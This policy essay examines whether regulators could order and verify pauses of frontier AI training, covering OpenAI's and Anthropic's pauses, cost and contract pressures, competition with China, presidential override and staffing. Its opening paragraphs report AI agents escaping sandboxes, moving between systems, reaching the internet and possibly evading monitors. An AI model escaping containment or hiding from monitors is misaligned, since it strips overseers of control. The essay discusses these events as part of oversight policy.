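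OpenAI's pause in September came closer to a hold in the middle of a run, because the company stopped a run that was under way before it paused the rest of its most advanced training. Qianlong, a Chinese news site, reports that the pause covered only internal development, so ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers kept running. OpenAI therefore kept earning revenue while it repaired its sandboxes.

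According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents that attacked OpenAI's defences during the pause escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, so the pause was useful. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. There could still be routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

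The September incident also shows that a developer willing to stop a run may not be able to do so quickly. Under the rule OpenAI announced in August, staff who couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes were expected to pause the activity. When the automatic stop failed, stopping the run by hand took far longer. A regulator's order would depend on the same staff and systems. Developers could test them with drills, as ships do with lifeboats, and report how long a complete stop takes.

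Anthropic's pause is harder to assess. According to Qianlong, after Anthropic's models escaped from badly configured outside tests, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. The company decided which training was essential. Outsiders don't know how many chips stopped, so they can't tell whether the pause delayed a frontier model or by how much.

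A compulsory hold would be hardest to enforce when the developer thinks the regulator is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to pause and when to restart, and could have changed their minds if a rival had released a better model. Their pauses are good evidence about the engineering and cost of a halt, but weak evidence about whether developers would obey an order to stop.

### Pressures against a hold

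Halting a run feels wasteful once money has been spent on it, though a checkpoint preserves most of what the money bought. The temptation to finish grows as the run proceeds. On day 26 of the 29-day run that cost $139 million, the developer would nearly have its product and would need to spend only about $14 million more to finish. The model is also at its most capable by then. Regulators would do better to stop a doubtful run early, which is another reason to test at several checkpoints.

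Computing contracts add to the pressure to keep training. An opinion piece on Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80 per cent of it. The part it can't cancel comes to about $113 million a day. News Anyway, citing SpaceX's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. A hold on one run wouldn't waste all of this, since the company could use the chips to serve customers. But it would still owe most of the money, so a long hold across all its training would be very expensive.

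The piece proposes a legal power to pause training regardless of such contracts. A developer could then not use its contracts as an excuse to keep training, but it would still owe the money. Developers and cloud companies could agree in advance to postpone some payments during an official hold, when the cloud company could rent the chips to others.

Shareholders could add to the resistance. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and according to the same piece, its investors are likely to fight any slowdown. But public ownership would also help a regulator, because a listed company that told shareholders it had stopped a run while secretly continuing would risk a securities fraud case, with auditors and shareholders' lawyers looking through its records.

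The most serious objection to a halt is competition. A developer that stops for a month may lose customers to an American competitor, and the country may lose ground to China. If a foreign company has already published the weights of an equally capable model, holding back an American one also does little to keep its abilities from criminals. This is a good argument against stopping a run merely because the model is capable, but a much weaker one against a hold for a broken sandbox, because a rival's model doesn't make the sandbox any safer. Applying the same triggers to every domestic developer would remove part of the commercial disadvantage.

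Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing "across labs and across countries", according to Forlini. The Common Dreams piece calls the race a collective-action problem, of a kind countries solve through agreements with monitoring and enforcement. It notes that the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, so inspectors could start there. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents. Either government could use it to send a warning, but it wouldn't let them confirm that the other had stopped training.

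Drug regulation offers some encouragement. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe long had looser rules for approving medicines than the United States, and that Europe then moved towards the American standard instead of the reverse. Many observers now consider the European system stricter. But drug companies wanted to sell in both markets, and neither government thought a slower drug trial threatened its military position.

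The US government would find it hard to argue that competition with China rules out pausing one domestic training run while it licenses Chinese buyers to acquire hardware for several. By May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the chip model concerned.

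A president could also override a hold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would issue holds, and the president can dismiss the secretary. A president might intervene to help an AI developer. In 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's decision to let younger teenagers buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge ordered the agency to lift the age limit in 2013.

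Quietly failing to impose a hold would be harder to challenge. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), prisoners facing execution wanted the FDA to act against the use of drugs that weren't approved for lethal injection. The Supreme Court ruled that judges normally can't review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Congress could write an exception for training holds, for example by requiring the Secretary to publish reasons for rejecting a recommendation from government testers. Publishing reasons would also help with the Cato Institute's fear of political punishment, because it would expose a hold that served only to hurt a company out of favour.

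The shortage of government experts may be the most ordinary obstacle. A hold needs people who can read an incident report at night and judge whether it describes an escape or a faulty log. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40 and takes leave. Separate desks for security, machine learning and law would need about 15 people, not counting those who review filings or inspect sites.

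Developers can lend staff to the regulator, as Anthropic has promised to do for government tests, but then the regulator depends on the companies it regulates. It would be safer for developers to pay fees into a common fund. A regulator could also keep its initial decision simple. If the network logs contradict the filing, an official can impose a short hold and bring in specialists before deciding whether to extend it.

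### After the November elections

The elections made a legal power to halt AI work more likely, though not necessarily one over training. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. A new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members and plans to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. If a law covered only deployment, a developer could still finish training such a model and use it internally.

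Lori Trahan may proceed with her revision of the FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Another bill is coming from Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override him, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats hold 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

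States may act before the federal government. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and won the attorney general's office in five more states. A state court could order a company within its jurisdiction to stop a run, as Florida has asked a court to do with OpenAI, but the state would have even fewer specialists than the federal government to check that the company had obeyed.

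The ability to verify a halt may develop before the power to order one. The leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill that Congress is finishing this winter, and the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November on Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas datacentres. Both measures address exports, but inspectors who learn to trace chips abroad and find out who is renting them would use much the same skills to verify a training hold at home.
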